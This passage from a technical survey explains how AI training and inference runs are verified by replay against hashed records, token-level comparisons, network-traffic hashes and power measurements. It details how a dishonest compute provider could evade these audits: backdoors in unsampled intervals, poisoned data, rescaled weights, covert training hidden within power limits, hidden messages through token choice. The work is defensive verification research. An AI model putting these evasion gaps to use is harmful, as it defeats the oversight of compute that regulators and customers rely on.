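In tests, OVIG caught every interval in which the provider had skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, secretly lowered the precision or altered the data. A subtler attack adds a small push toward a chosen wrong answer, as strong as the check allows. Without any check, this attack changed 86% of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B. With OVIG it changed none, even with intervals of 2,000 steps. At that length, a simple distance check in the style of Proof-of-Learning let every attack through. Each test had 100 targets, so OVIG's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

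These results apply only to intervals that the committee opens. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the run has 500 intervals, and a committee that opens 5% of them draws 25. A provider who plants a backdoor in one interval therefore escapes detection 95% of the time.

Longer intervals also reduce the number of independent draws. If a provider falsifies 1% of the steps and scatters them at random, nearly every interval contains some of them, and the first replay should expose the fraud. But if the provider concentrates them in 5 of the 500 intervals, 25 draws have only about a 23% chance of finding one of those intervals. With a checkpoint after every step, the committee could replay the same 5% of the run as 50,000 separate draws and would be practically certain to find a false step. As with Cankaya's batches, the number of draws matters more than the amount of computation. A verifier who has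 enough storage should choose many short intervals over a few long ones.

The paper puts the added computation at 14.3% for a committee of five that opens 5% of the intervals. This looks low, since five members each replaying 5% of the steps at normal speed would add 25%. Opening fewer intervals takes less computation but requires a larger deposit from the provider. The paper estimates the deposit for this run at $256 if the committee opens 10% of the intervals, $493 at 5% and $2,436 at 1%.

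An honest provider can lose its deposit too, because a single rejected interval fails the whole audit. The researchers assume that this happens to 0.5% of honest providers. When they reused limits from one dataset on another, up to 1.1% of honest intervals failed. At that rate, an audit of 25 intervals would fail an honest provider about 24% of the time. The limits therefore need recalibrating when the data change.

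## What can be replayed when some tensors are missing?

A verifier rarely has every tensor of a run. When Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, they published a hash of the training state at every step but released the state itself only every 100 steps. Provers also lose files, or leave out tensors that are easy to recompute. *FlashProve-Next*, for example, never hashes a language model's scores for the next token, because the verifier can recompute them from the weights and the model's last hidden state (the vector the final layer produces for a token).

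A record has partial binding if some tensors that the graph needs have no stored value, no hash, or neither. "Partial binding" is a descriptive phrase, not a standard term. Each tensor in such a record is in one of four states:

| What the verifier has | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| value and hash | run operators on the tensor, knowing that it hasn't changed since the prover committed to it |
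| value only | run operators on it, without knowing whether the prover has changed it since the run |
| hash only | recognize the right tensor, but not run anything on it |
| neither | nothing, unless it can recompute the tensor from others |

If a tensor is missing but its hash was recorded, the verifier can often recover it. The verifier can accept a copy from any source, trusted or not, because a wrong copy won't match the hash. When the verifier has a tensor's value but no hash to check it against, every later result depends on the assumption that the real run used that value.

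### The replay rule

The verifier can work out what is replayable in one pass through the graph:

1. Hash every tensor it holds and compare the result with the record. Treat any tensor that fails as missing.
2. Go to the next operator in the graph's order. If any of its inputs is unavailable, skip it.
3. Otherwise run it, and compare the output with the recorded hash or value if there is one.
4. Mark the output as available and return to step 2.

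One pass is enough because every operator comes after the ones that supply its inputs. If an input is still missing when the verifier reaches an operator, no later operator can produce it.

A matching hash is evidence about the computation only if the verifier recomputed the tensor in step 3. If the verifier loaded the tensor in step 1, a match shows only that the file is intact, because the recorded hash could have been computed from a false value.

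*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) arranges the work of AI agents as a graph in which each node runs once its dependencies are ready. If the hash of a node's specification and inputs hasn't changed, the software restores the node's stored result instead of running it again. This is a reasonable way to save work, but it can't catch a dishonest prover, because the hash doesn't cover the output and the software would restore a false result too.

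*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes an audit of hardware benchmarks that comes closer to the rule. The auditor hashes every item in the archive, checks the links between items, and recomputes each summary, such as a median, from the measurements it refers to. Audit time grows in proportion to the size of the archive. Because the auditor loads the measurements without recomputing them, an invented measurement would pass the audit.

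In reinforcement learning, too, an auditor can restart the simulated environment from recorded seeds and reproduce every logged transition without rerunning the training of the network that acted in it. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) therefore warns that an intact chain of hashes and an exact replay don't establish that the claimed training produced the record.

### Missing tensors in the small network

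For the small network, suppose the record contains all the hashes and the verifier holds every value except those in the first column. An operator is "checked" if the verifier can run it and compare the result with the record. It is "consistent" if the verifier can't run it but holds its output, and that output matches the recorded hash. It is "unchecked" if the verifier can't run it and doesn't have its output.

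| Missing values | f | g | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | checked | checked | checked |
| x | consistent | checked | checked |
| W2 | checked | consistent | checked |
| r | checked | consistent | checked |
| x, h1 and h2, so that only H(x) is left of the input | unchecked | unchecked | consistent |

**If h1 and h2 are missing,** the verifier recomputes both from x and loses nothing. If the prover recorded 13 instead of 12 for y, the hashes of h1 and h2 match but the hash of y doesn't, so the fault is in k.

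If the hashes of h1 and h2 are missing too, the verifier still finds that y should be 12, but it can't tell which of the three operators produced the error. A match also proves less, because an error in h1 can leave y unchanged. If the prover had computed h1 as (3, 100), g would have turned it into (6, 103), dropout would have removed the second entry, and y would still be 12.

If x is missing, the verifier starts from h1 and checks g and k. It can't run f, so it can't tell whether h1 came from the customer's input. In this small example, it could work backward to x, because only x = (1, 2) gives (3, 6) when multiplied by W1, and then check the answer against H(x). Real networks round their results and discard information along the way, so the rule only allows working forward.

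**If W2 is missing**, the verifier cannot replay g. Both h1 and h2 match their hashes, but many different matrices would turn h1 into h2. The check of k also depends on h2 being right, which the verifier could confirm only by replaying g. Missing weights are usually the easiest gap to fill, since the verifier can download a published model, hash its copy of W2 and compare the result with H(W2).

If r is missing, the verifier can still multiply h1 by W2 to get (6, 9). Dropout either doubles an entry or sets it to zero, so the recorded h2 of (12, 0) is a possible result. This confirms the 6, but it doesn't confirm the 9 or show whether the generator really dropped that entry. The verifier could also search for r. The toy generator has 16 keys and 256 counters, so there are only 4,096 candidates to compare with H(r). A real Philox state has 192 bits, too many for a blind search, but a state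 that started from a seed such as 42 and a predictable counter would be easy to find.

If x is gone and only its hash H(x) is left, the verifier can't run anything, even though it has all the weights. It can still hash y to confirm that the prover hasn't changed it. If the customer still has x, the verifier can use it to check all three operators.

Losing an intermediate tensor does little harm as long as its hash survives, but without the hash the verifier can no longer locate an error. Losing an input is worse, because the verifier can't replay the operators that need it or anything after them, up to the next tensor the verifier holds. A prover with limited space should keep the inputs, the random state and all the hashes, and discard intermediate values first.

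### Inputs that the graph leaves out

The rule assumes that the graph lists everything an operator reads. Ordinary training shows what happens if it doesn't, because training software often replays part of the forward pass. It discards intermediate tensors to save memory, then recomputes them when the backward pass needs them.

In the small network, the gradient for W3 is h2 when the gradient at y is 1. With counter 4, h2 is (12, 0). If the software discards h2 and recomputes it after the counter reaches 5, dropout keeps both entries and h2 becomes (12, 18). The gradient is then wrong, but the program gives no error.

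*State-Aware Activation Recomputation with Replay Contracts and Selective Preservation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in PyTorch with small programs that use random numbers and overwrite parts of their memory. With PyTorch's saving of the random state switched off, the recomputation went wrong in all 400 usable test conditions. With it switched on, which is the default, 200 conditions were correct. The other 200 still went wrong because the programs also used a hidden buffer, a stretch of memory that PyTorch didn't restore because it hadn't been declared. Once the researchers declared and restored these buffers as well, all 400 matched.

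PyTorch's documentation doesn't promise correct results for programs with hidden state, so this isn't a bug. But a verifier who follows the replay rule would make the same mistake. It would find every listed input available, run the operator, get a different result and blame an honest prover.

A saved copy of a buffer can also be the wrong version, because the tensor an operator read from it may be overwritten before the run ends. Zhang and colleagues therefore identify each value by the operation that wrote it, not by its place in memory. A record should do the same and give each version its own hash. Storing all the versions needn't take much space if each write changes only a little. In one test with a 1 GiB buffer, 64 versions and writes to 0.1% of the buffer at a time, saving only the changed regions used about 5% as much memory as saving the whole buffer each time.

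### Rebuilding from the nearest checkpoint

If the prover saves the training state every g steps, the last checkpoint before step i is at step

g × ⌊(i − 1)/g⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To check step 35 with a checkpoint every five steps, the verifier loads the state from step 30 and replays steps 31 to 35.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this on 100 steps of fine-tuning for a model with 7 billion weights. The experiment included three false records, one of which gave the size of the weight update at step 35 as zero. After the prover had committed to the whole run, the verifier drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, for which its replay gave an update of about 0.085. By then it had replayed 34 steps, some of them more than once, in 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself. In separate timings, replaying a step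 took about 3.6 seconds and loading a checkpoint took 0.1 seconds, so the distance to the nearest checkpoint largely determines how long an audit takes.

The gaps between checkpoints are much wider in OPEN-1B. One machine with eight H100 GPUs processed about 42,000 tokens per second and each step used 4.7 million tokens, so a single H100 would need about 15 minutes per step. An auditor who wants to check the last step before a checkpoint has to replay all 100 steps since the previous one, which would take about 25 hours. The auditor can compare the state with a published hash after every step, and the first mismatch identifies the faulty step. If the weights and the optimizer's two running averages each use four bytes per number, saving every state would take about 1.9 TB per 100 steps, while the hashes take 3.2 KB.

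A prover can discard states like this only if the replay is exact, because a nearly correct state would have a different hash. For the 7-billion-weight model, Xia and colleagues found that repeatable kernels and recording together made training take 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the texts. Hashing and saving checkpoints accounted for less than one percentage point of that.

The record must include certain hashes. Xia and colleagues removed bindings from it one at a time and found that without the base model's identity, a prover could swap the model unnoticed. Without the hash of each batch, data that the parties had not agreed on could get in, and without the checkpoint hashes, the last checkpoint could be forged. In each case the verifier could still replay the steps, but it could no longer tell whether it was starting from the right tensors.

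### Blocks of layers and steps

A verifier with little memory may not be able to replay even one complete training step. AFTUNE, the auditing system by Jin and colleagues, therefore divides training in two directions. It groups consecutive layers and consecutive steps, so that a block might cover layers 5 to 8 during steps 17 to 24. For each block, the provider records only the tensors at the edges:

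- the activations (the forward-pass tensors) that enter and leave the group of layers, for every step
- the gradients that enter and leave it in the backward pass, for every step
- the weights and optimizer state of these layers at the start and end of the group of steps

Tensors inside the block don't need to be stored or hashed. To check the block, the verifier starts with the recorded weights, runs the layers forward on the activations entering the block, and compares the result with the activations leaving it. It then runs backward from the recorded gradient, updates the weights and continues with the next step. After the last step, its weights should match those recorded at the end of the block. In AFTUNE, this replay runs in an enclave, an isolated part of the provider's hardware, so the client never sees the weights.

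The tensor that leaves one group of layers is the same one that enters the next, so the provider needs to store and hash it only once. A model with 40 layers in groups of four has 11 boundary tensors per step, including the first group's input and the last group's output. Recording each group's input and output separately would take 20.

AFTUNE can also skip most of the weight checkpoints. By default, it saves the weights at the start of every eighth group of steps and keeps only hashes for the others. When a client picks a block without saved weights, the provider rebuilds the weights on a GPU from the last checkpoint. The enclave accepts them only if their hash matches the saved one, so they must be identical bit for bit. It allows a small tolerance when replaying the block, because it runs on a CPU, which rounds differently from the GPU. AFTUNE puts layers whose kernels aren't repeatable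 into their own blocks and saves their weights every time.

### Neighboring blocks must share a boundary

Two blocks can each pass replay even though the whole run is wrong, if they use different values for the tensor between them. Suppose one block of the small network contains f and another contains g and k. A prover who wants the output to be 16 could record h1 as (3, 6) for the first block and as (4, 6) for the second. The first block passes because f gives (3, 6). The second also passes because g turns (4, 6) into (16, 0) and k turns that into 16. The verifier detects the mismatch only if it compares the two hashes of h1.

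If the blocks share one hash, the prover has to choose between (3, 6), which makes the second block fail, and (4, 6), which makes the first one fail. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, use shared boundaries like this for cryptographic proofs of inference, and point out that a false tensor between two otherwise honest pieces breaks both. Here, a prover who recorded (4, 6) but left h2 and y unchanged would fail the checks of f and g. To reduce this to one failure, the prover has to recompute everything after the false tensor, which gives 16 in this example.

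Jin and colleagues extend the argument to the whole grid. Verifying the block before a given block confirms the activations that enter it, verifying the block after it confirms its gradients, and verifying the same layers in the previous group of steps confirms its weights. This chain of checks ends at the base model, whose hash the provider published in advance, and at the client's own data.

The chain's reliability depends on which blocks someone has checked. If a false block escapes the sample, its hashes become what Jin and colleagues call new trust anchors for its neighbors. Further tampering in other blocks remains detectable, as they say, but untampered blocks that receive the false tensor will process it correctly and pass. In the Llama-2-70B test by Lim and Yong, the prover committed to the boundaries of all 163 pieces of the computation but proved only five, always including the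 two at the ends. A single false piece between the ends had a 3 in 161 chance, or 1.9%, of being selected.

AFTUNE's written procedure also has a gap, because it checks only whether the hash of each loaded tensor appears anywhere in the block's set of hashes. Taken literally, this would allow a prover to swap two weight tensors of the same shape within a block, as with W1 and W2. To prevent this, each hash needs a label that gives the tensor's layer and role.

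### What AFTUNE costs

Jin and colleagues measured AFTUNE on 2,048 training samples (128 steps of 16). Without AFTUNE, fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on them took 115 seconds. The last two columns give the worst-case time to rebuild the weights for one block and the time to check the block in the enclave.

| Block size | Added training time | Storage | Rebuilding | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 13 s | 30 s |
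| 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 28 s | 78 s |
| 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 40 s | 122 s |
| all layers × 1 step | 64% | 553 GB | 145 s | too large for the enclave |

Larger blocks save space and slow down training less, but each check takes longer and cheating is easier to hide. Jin and colleagues calculated that if a provider replaces every layer of Llama-3.1-8B during a single step, a client that checks 20% of the blocks has a 98% chance of catching it when each block has two layers. The chance falls to 87% with four-layer blocks, because the attack then touches half as many blocks.

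Checking is more effective when it targets the blocks that an attack would affect. If 10% of the training samples are poisoned, checking a random 20% of all blocks catches the poisoning only 36% of the time. Checking half as many blocks, chosen only from those that read the training data, catches it 98% of the time. Those blocks make up only about an eighth of the total, so this checks most of them.

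Storage is the main obstacle. At 206 GB per 2,048 samples, Jin and colleagues' example of three passes over 100,000 samples would take about 30 TB. Most of this is probably activations and gradients, because training Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, which trains only small additional matrices, still took 115 GB, compared with 146 GB for training all its weights with SGD. Saving fewer weight checkpoints therefore helps less than one might expect.

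Checking every block would also be slow. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so splitting the 128-step job into blocks of four layers and eight steps gives at least 160 blocks. Checking them one after another would take about three and a half hours, while the job itself took about two minutes. The checks can run in parallel and don't need GPUs, but AFTUNE is better suited to checking a sample of blocks.

Inference is much easier to store than training because it has no gradients and the weights don't change. The record for one request to Qwen3-14B took 0.9 to 3.2 MB, and checking a block took 18 to 27 seconds.

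### Eighty tensors or eighty hashes

A prover who can rely on exact replay doesn't have to store the boundary tensors. Llama-2-70B, for example, has 80 transformer blocks (the repeated units of attention and feed-forward layers) and represents each token with 8,192 numbers. For a text of 4,096 tokens in a 16-bit format, the tensor that leaves each block takes up 64 MiB (4,096 × 8,192 × 2 bytes).

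| What the prover keeps | Size for 80 blocks | Where a replay can start |
|---|---|---|
| all boundary tensors | 5 GiB | at any block |
| every tenth boundary tensor, and all hashes | 512 MiB plus 2.5 KiB | at the input and after every tenth block |
| only the hashes | 2.5 KiB | at the input |

The hashes take about two million times less space than the tensors. If the prover also keeps the input and the weights, the hashes are enough for a verifier to replay the blocks in order, check each result against its hash, and find the first block that went wrong.

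Without the stored tensors, the verifier can't skip ahead. To check block 60, it first has to run the previous 59 blocks, whereas with the stored tensors 80 machines could each check one block at the same time. It also can't check the blocks after the first error. If the replay differs from the record after block 37, the verifier doesn't have the tensor that the prover passed to block 38, so it can't tell whether the prover computed the remaining 43 blocks correctly from there. With stored tensors, it could load the prover's version and continue.

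For a dispute about a single request, keeping only hashes is clearly the better choice, because one error is enough to reject the result and one pass through the model takes little time. Storing tensors is worth the space when the verifier's hardware rounds differently from the original hardware, when the verifier can fit only part of the model in memory, or when a replay from the start would take days, as in training.

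### One late tensor as a fingerprint

Cankaya goes further and proposes keeping a single hash for the whole run. The prover hashes one tensor from deep in the computation, such as the last layer's hidden state for the last token of a long text. In Llama-2-70B, that is a vector of 8,192 numbers. The verifier replays the model on the same text with the same setup, hashes its own copy of the vector, and compares the two hashes.

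One vector can reflect so much of the computation because of attention. In every layer, the last token draws on the keys and values of the tokens before it, and those depend on the layers below. If the prover used different weights or a different number format, or left out part of the text, at least one bit of the vector's 8,192 numbers will almost certainly change. The prover stores 32 bytes and doesn't have to keep any activations.

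The hash reflects everything that affects the vector, but not everything the machine did. Cankaya's experiments showed that the text of other requests in the batch, the number of GPUs that share the layers and some changes in batch size don't affect the vector, so a prover could misreport any of these without changing the hash. A small error can also be lost before it reaches the vector, like the 100 that dropout removed from h1.

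A more serious gap is that the vector doesn't show whether the model chose the tokens in the text. In the last layer, the last token uses the keys and values of earlier tokens but not their final hidden states, which determine which tokens the model should have chosen. The vector depends only on the tokens that are in the text, so, as with TOPLOC, the record would look correct even if a cheaper model had written the text. To close this gap, the verifier has to also compute the earlier tokens' final states and use the recorded random state to check that they lead to the recorded text.

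If the fingerprint doesn't match, the verifier learns only that something differed. The cause might be a false answer or a mistake in the recorded batch size. The prover could also hash the last token's vector after every tenth block, for a total of eight hashes (256 bytes). The first mismatch would then usually narrow the search to ten blocks. Storing the vectors themselves would take only 128 KiB, but the verifier couldn't start a replay from them because the next block needs the vectors of all 4,096 tokens.

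## What do inputs and outputs alone show?

Many records contain no internal tensors. An ordinary chatbot log, for example, has only the prompts, the answers and perhaps some settings. A verifier who also has the weights, the graph and the random state can replay the whole run. If any of these is missing, the verifier can only test whether the output is plausible.

Suppose the small network's record contains only x = (1, 2) and an output y:

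| What else the verifier has | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| weights, graph and random state r | y must be 12, so a record of 13 or 30 is false |
| weights and graph | y must be 0, 12, 18 or 30, so 13 is false but 30 passes |
| graph only | any number could be right |

The second row has four values because dropout can keep or drop each of two entries. A plausibility test like this can catch some false outputs, but it can't confirm that an output is correct.

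### Different weights, identical outputs

Even a perfect end-to-end replay doesn't show which weights the prover used. To see why, add a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after the first multiplication in the small network. Then double every entry of W1 and halve every entry of W2:

| Stage | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| x times W1 | (3, 6) | (6, 12) |
| after ReLU | (3, 6) | (6, 12) |
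| times W2 | (6, 9) | (6, 9) |
| y, after dropout and W3 | 12 | 12 |

The outputs agree to the last bit for every input, because a floating-point number consists of digits and a power of two, and doubling it changes only the power.

1. In the first multiplication, every product and every partial sum is exactly twice as large as before. The digits are the same, so rounding removes the same ones.
2. Doubling doesn't change a number's sign, so ReLU zeroes the same entries and passes on the others, exactly doubled.
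3. In the second multiplication, each doubled number meets a halved weight. Their product is the same as before, and so is everything after it.

No set of prompts can distinguish the two versions unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format (overflow or underflow). There are far more than two versions, because the prover can rescale each intermediate number separately. A layer with 4,096 of them has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ versions even if the only choice is whether to double each one. Llama models don't use ReLU, but doubling the "up" matrix and halving the matrix after it also leaves the output unchanged, because the layer uses the result of "up" only as a multiplier.

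The two versions have different hashes, so a record meant to identify the weights needs a weight hash. Which version ran doesn't matter to a customer who only wants correct answers, but it does matter to someone who trains the model further. Rescaling halves the gradient for W1 and doubles the one for W2, so the two versions diverge from the first training step.

If the verifier replays the computation with weights that match the published hash and gets the recorded outputs, it knows that the published weights produce those outputs. The prover's chip could still have held a rescaled copy of the weights, which the verifier could detect only with an internal hash such as H(h1).

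### Comparing tokens under the same seed

A language model outputs text, and the verifier may have a different GPU from the provider's. Karvonen and colleagues published a method for this case, DiFR ("divergence from reference"), in November 2025. The verifier needs the weights, the sampling settings and the seed, but the provider only has to record the text.

Many serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, and the temperature determines how much it affects the choice. Suppose "yes" has a score of 2.0 and "no" has 1.5, and the seed gives noise of 0.2 and 1.1. The totals are 2.2 and 2.6, so the model should write "no".

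The verifier checks a recorded answer like this:

1. It runs the model once over the prompt and the whole answer, which gives the scores at every position. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the text.
2. It regenerates the noise from the seed and works out which token it would have picked at each position.
3. It subtracts the recorded token's total from the total of its own pick. The result is 0 if the tokens are the same. If the record says "yes" in the example, it is 2.6 − 2.2 = 0.4.
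4. It averages these margins over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compares the average with those of honest runs.

A rounding difference of 0.01 wouldn't change the choice in this example. If the provider had secretly compressed the model and this had raised the score for "yes" to 2.5, the provider's model would have written "yes", and the verifier would see the margin of 0.4.

One token is weak evidence, because a language model often gives a single next token nearly all the probability, so the verifier needs many tokens. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 95% to almost 100% of tokens matched in honest runs, depending on the GPUs and software. With the weights compressed to four bits, 93% still matched, and with the wrong seed, 85% did.

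The table shows how well the method separated honest from altered runs of this model, the hardest of the three that Karvonen and colleagues tested. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The figures cover only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Tokens | Wrong seed | Four-bit weights | Eight-bit key/value cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
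| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline score, above 0.999 for four-bit weights within 300 tokens, is calculated without a limit on false alarms. With the 1% limit, the score is 0.977. The method misses the small temperature change because honest runs on different GPUs vary too much. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

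An average over thousands of tokens is good evidence about a provider's usual service but weak evidence about any particular answer. Falsifying one short reply in a large batch would barely change the average. To check a single important answer, the verifier needs an exact replay or evidence from inside the model.

In the activation variant of DiFR, the provider takes a vector of the model's activations at a token, multiplies it by a random matrix that both sides can generate, and records the few resulting numbers. The verifier does the same with its own vector and measures the distance between the two results. Such random projections roughly preserve distances, so the verifier can compare eight numbers instead of several thousand.

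This gives evidence even where the tokens agree. Under the same 1% limit, the score for four-bit weights was 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four. The eight-bit cache needed 16 tokens to reach 0.998. Karvonen and colleagues found that the fingerprints needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC's, they don't show how the provider chose the tokens. A run with the wrong seed scored 0.507, which is about chance.

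### What is lost without the seed

A verifier that has the weights but not the seed can run the model to compute how likely each token was, but it cannot determine which one the model should have picked. In the example, it would accept either "yes" or "no". The check therefore tests only whether the output is plausible.

The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log(p) over the recorded tokens, where p is the probability that the verifier's model gives to each token. It is low when those probabilities are high. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting changes such as compressed weights takes about five to ten times as many tokens with cross-entropy as with DiFR.

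A provider can also easily fool a cross-entropy check. For Qwen3-8B, cross-entropy averaged 0.38 in honest runs and 0.40 with four-bit weights. Lowering the temperature to 0.89 made the four-bit model choose likely words more often, which reduced its average to 0.37. For Llama 3.1 8B, lowering the temperature reduced detection almost to chance, while DiFR with the seed still worked. Without the seed, a provider can also hide information by choosing among tokens that would all pass the check.

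A verifier can avoid the problem by asking for answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token and needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. One closely matched the uncompressed model and another closely matched an eight-bit version, as each had advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore doesn't show that a provider ran a worse model, only that it ran something different. A dishonest provider could also run the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

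Customers of a company that keeps its weights secret can't run any of these checks themselves. They can compare the service's answers with other answers, but that is an even weaker check.

### Hashing all traffic in and out of a data center

All of these methods start from a log, and a prover that writes the log can leave things out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording traffic on the network cables instead. A device on every link between the data center and the outside world would hash the contents of all traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover would keep the traffic itself, or enough data to recreate it.

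The prover gets a copy of the hashes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fiber, so it can check that the device sends the verifier nothing else. The device also overwrites packet fields, such as port numbers, that the prover could use for hidden messages, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule.

To see how the verifier would check a hash, suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. One prompt produces 120 tokens and the next produces 70. The first hash, h₁, then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. A check of h₁ has four steps:

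1. The verifier picks h₁ from the hashes it has stored.
2. The prover looks up which answers it covers and sends both prompts, both outputs and the token positions to a secure facility.
3. The facility runs the model on both prompts and rebuilds the 150 packets in their original order, including the text that the service wraps around each token.
4. It hashes the packets and compares the result with h₁.

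Since the hashes have to match exactly, the facility needs a bitwise replay, the random state, and every identifier and timestamp in the wrapping text. It also has to split the data into packets at the same points, but on ordinary operating systems those points vary from run to run.

Alternatively, the prover can store the traffic. The facility can then hash the stored bytes, extract the prompts and tokens, and replay the model separately. This keeps the exact comparison for the stored bytes and lets the verifier use a tolerance for the model replay, as in DiFR. This approach looks more practical for existing services.

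Storage is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. A data center with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second and sending 200 bytes per token, would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives to store this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Storing a hash for every packet would add 200 petabytes, which falls to 1.3 petabytes with one hash for every 150 packets.

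The device exists only as a design and a simulation in Python. The simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, while the example data center would send out 320 gigabits per second, about 8,000 times as much. Fast hashing chips, optical splitters and devices that rewrite packets exist separately, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Nobody has yet shown that the parts work together or withstand an attack.

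### The place of traffic hashes in MIRI's design

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* presents a broader plan that uses these devices. It describes a system for rival governments that don't trust each other's chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published the plan as a working draft open to objections.

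The plan collects evidence mainly through the traffic hashes. For inference, the devices could surround groups of a few hundred accelerators, so that the heavy traffic between chips stays inside and only prompts, answers, files and control messages cross the boundary. Training would need a much larger boundary, or devices on the internal links, which carry far more data.

A hash doesn't show whether the bytes behind it belong to a chatbot's answer or a software update, so the prover also writes a manifest that labels the hashes. For example, it might label a range of hashes as the reply to a particular request. The verifier can use the manifest to choose what to check, and doesn't have to trust it because the check shows whether the label is true.

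The checks would take place in an isolated facility with at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system compares the data with the hashes and the manifest, then replays the model. If all three agree, they release a short verdict. Otherwise, the response depends on what went wrong:

- If the prover can't supply data that match a hash, it fails the check outright.
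- If the data match but the replay gives a different output, the cause could be a false claim, wrong metadata or a technical fault, so the parties investigate.
- If the three systems disagree with one another, they release nothing, and the parties investigate that too.

### Does a clean sample show that nothing else ran?

Cankaya and colleagues argue that after enough successful checks, the verifier can be confident that the prover ran no hidden work, because the prover's machines wouldn't have had the time or capacity for it. The checks can show, by the sampling formula, that nearly all the records are true, but they can't show that the recorded work kept the machines busy. Hidden work that sends nothing out leaves no record for the verifier to sample.

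Suppose a data center has 1,000 accelerators that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together, they could do 8.6 × 10²² operations in a day. If the recorded requests account for 3.5 × 10²², every request may replay perfectly while 5.1 × 10²² operations, about 60% of the capacity, remain unexplained. That would be enough to train a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

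The gap isn't evidence of cheating, since servers wait for customers and chips wait for data from memory. But the verifier needs an account of total capacity to know how large the gap is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could use to report each customer's computing:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

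The chip's data sheet lists its peak speed, and inspectors can count the chips they know about. (Chips at a secret site are a separate problem.) Utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips reach, is harder to verify. If the prover's own software reports it, a dishonest prover can choose a figure that fits the declared work.

The verifier can't safely calculate utilization from its replays either. If two customers send the same prompt at temperature zero, the prover can compute the answer once and send it twice. Both records replay correctly, but the second took almost no computation and left the hardware free for other work. Cankaya's overview proposes simulating how busy the prover's hardware should have been and comparing this with its actual output, but the work it refers to is still unpublished.

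### Measuring electricity from outside

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter outside the chips could give a measurement that doesn't depend on the prover's software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss, assuming that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. The smaller of two limits sets the maximum amount of hidden work.

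The energy limit is loose because the same operation can use different amounts of energy, depending on the numbers, their format and the chip's voltage. Suppose 100 declared operations could use between 0.8 and 1 unit each, so the verifier has to accept a reading of 100 units. A prover who completes them with 80 units has 20 left, enough for 40 hidden operations that use half a unit each.

The other limit is time. If the declared work needs at least a fraction h of the available time, and the hidden work runs γ times as fast, the hidden work can be at most

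γ × (1 − h)

as a fraction of the machine's capacity for declared work. An A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers. If the declared 16-bit work takes half the time, the other half is therefore enough for hidden 8-bit work equal to the machine's entire declared capacity.

With measurements from A100 GPUs, the bound was 1.16 times the declared capacity in the worst case. That figure combines the values most favorable to a cheater, which may not all be possible at once. However, one schedule hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity while using the same total energy as honest work, so a power meter alone is a weak check. The bound fell to 0.059 when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under the observed conditions and the prover faced other restrictions. In a data center with 100,000 GPUs, that is still as much work as 5,900 of them could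 do at full speed.

The pattern of the current may reveal more than the total. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply cable of one H200 GPU and recorded the current while the GPU was idle, while it read prompts and while it generated text. A program learned the patterns in these recordings and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

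These results are much more encouraging than the bound on total power, but they cover a narrower case. The hidden work was always training a model with only 168 million weights, and the disguises weren't designed to defeat this detector. Hidden inference with an undeclared model would probably look much more like the permitted work.

The detector also depends on clean reference recordings. One set determines what counts as normal, and another sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows in the second set, the detector missed all the training in one of the three runs in which training and inference shared the GPU side by side. It raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the problem, and tests with ordinary training didn't reveal it either, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of those windows. The verifier therefore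 has to know that nothing else ran during the reference recordings, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Inspectors could, however, load the software themselves for a few hours on a few machines.

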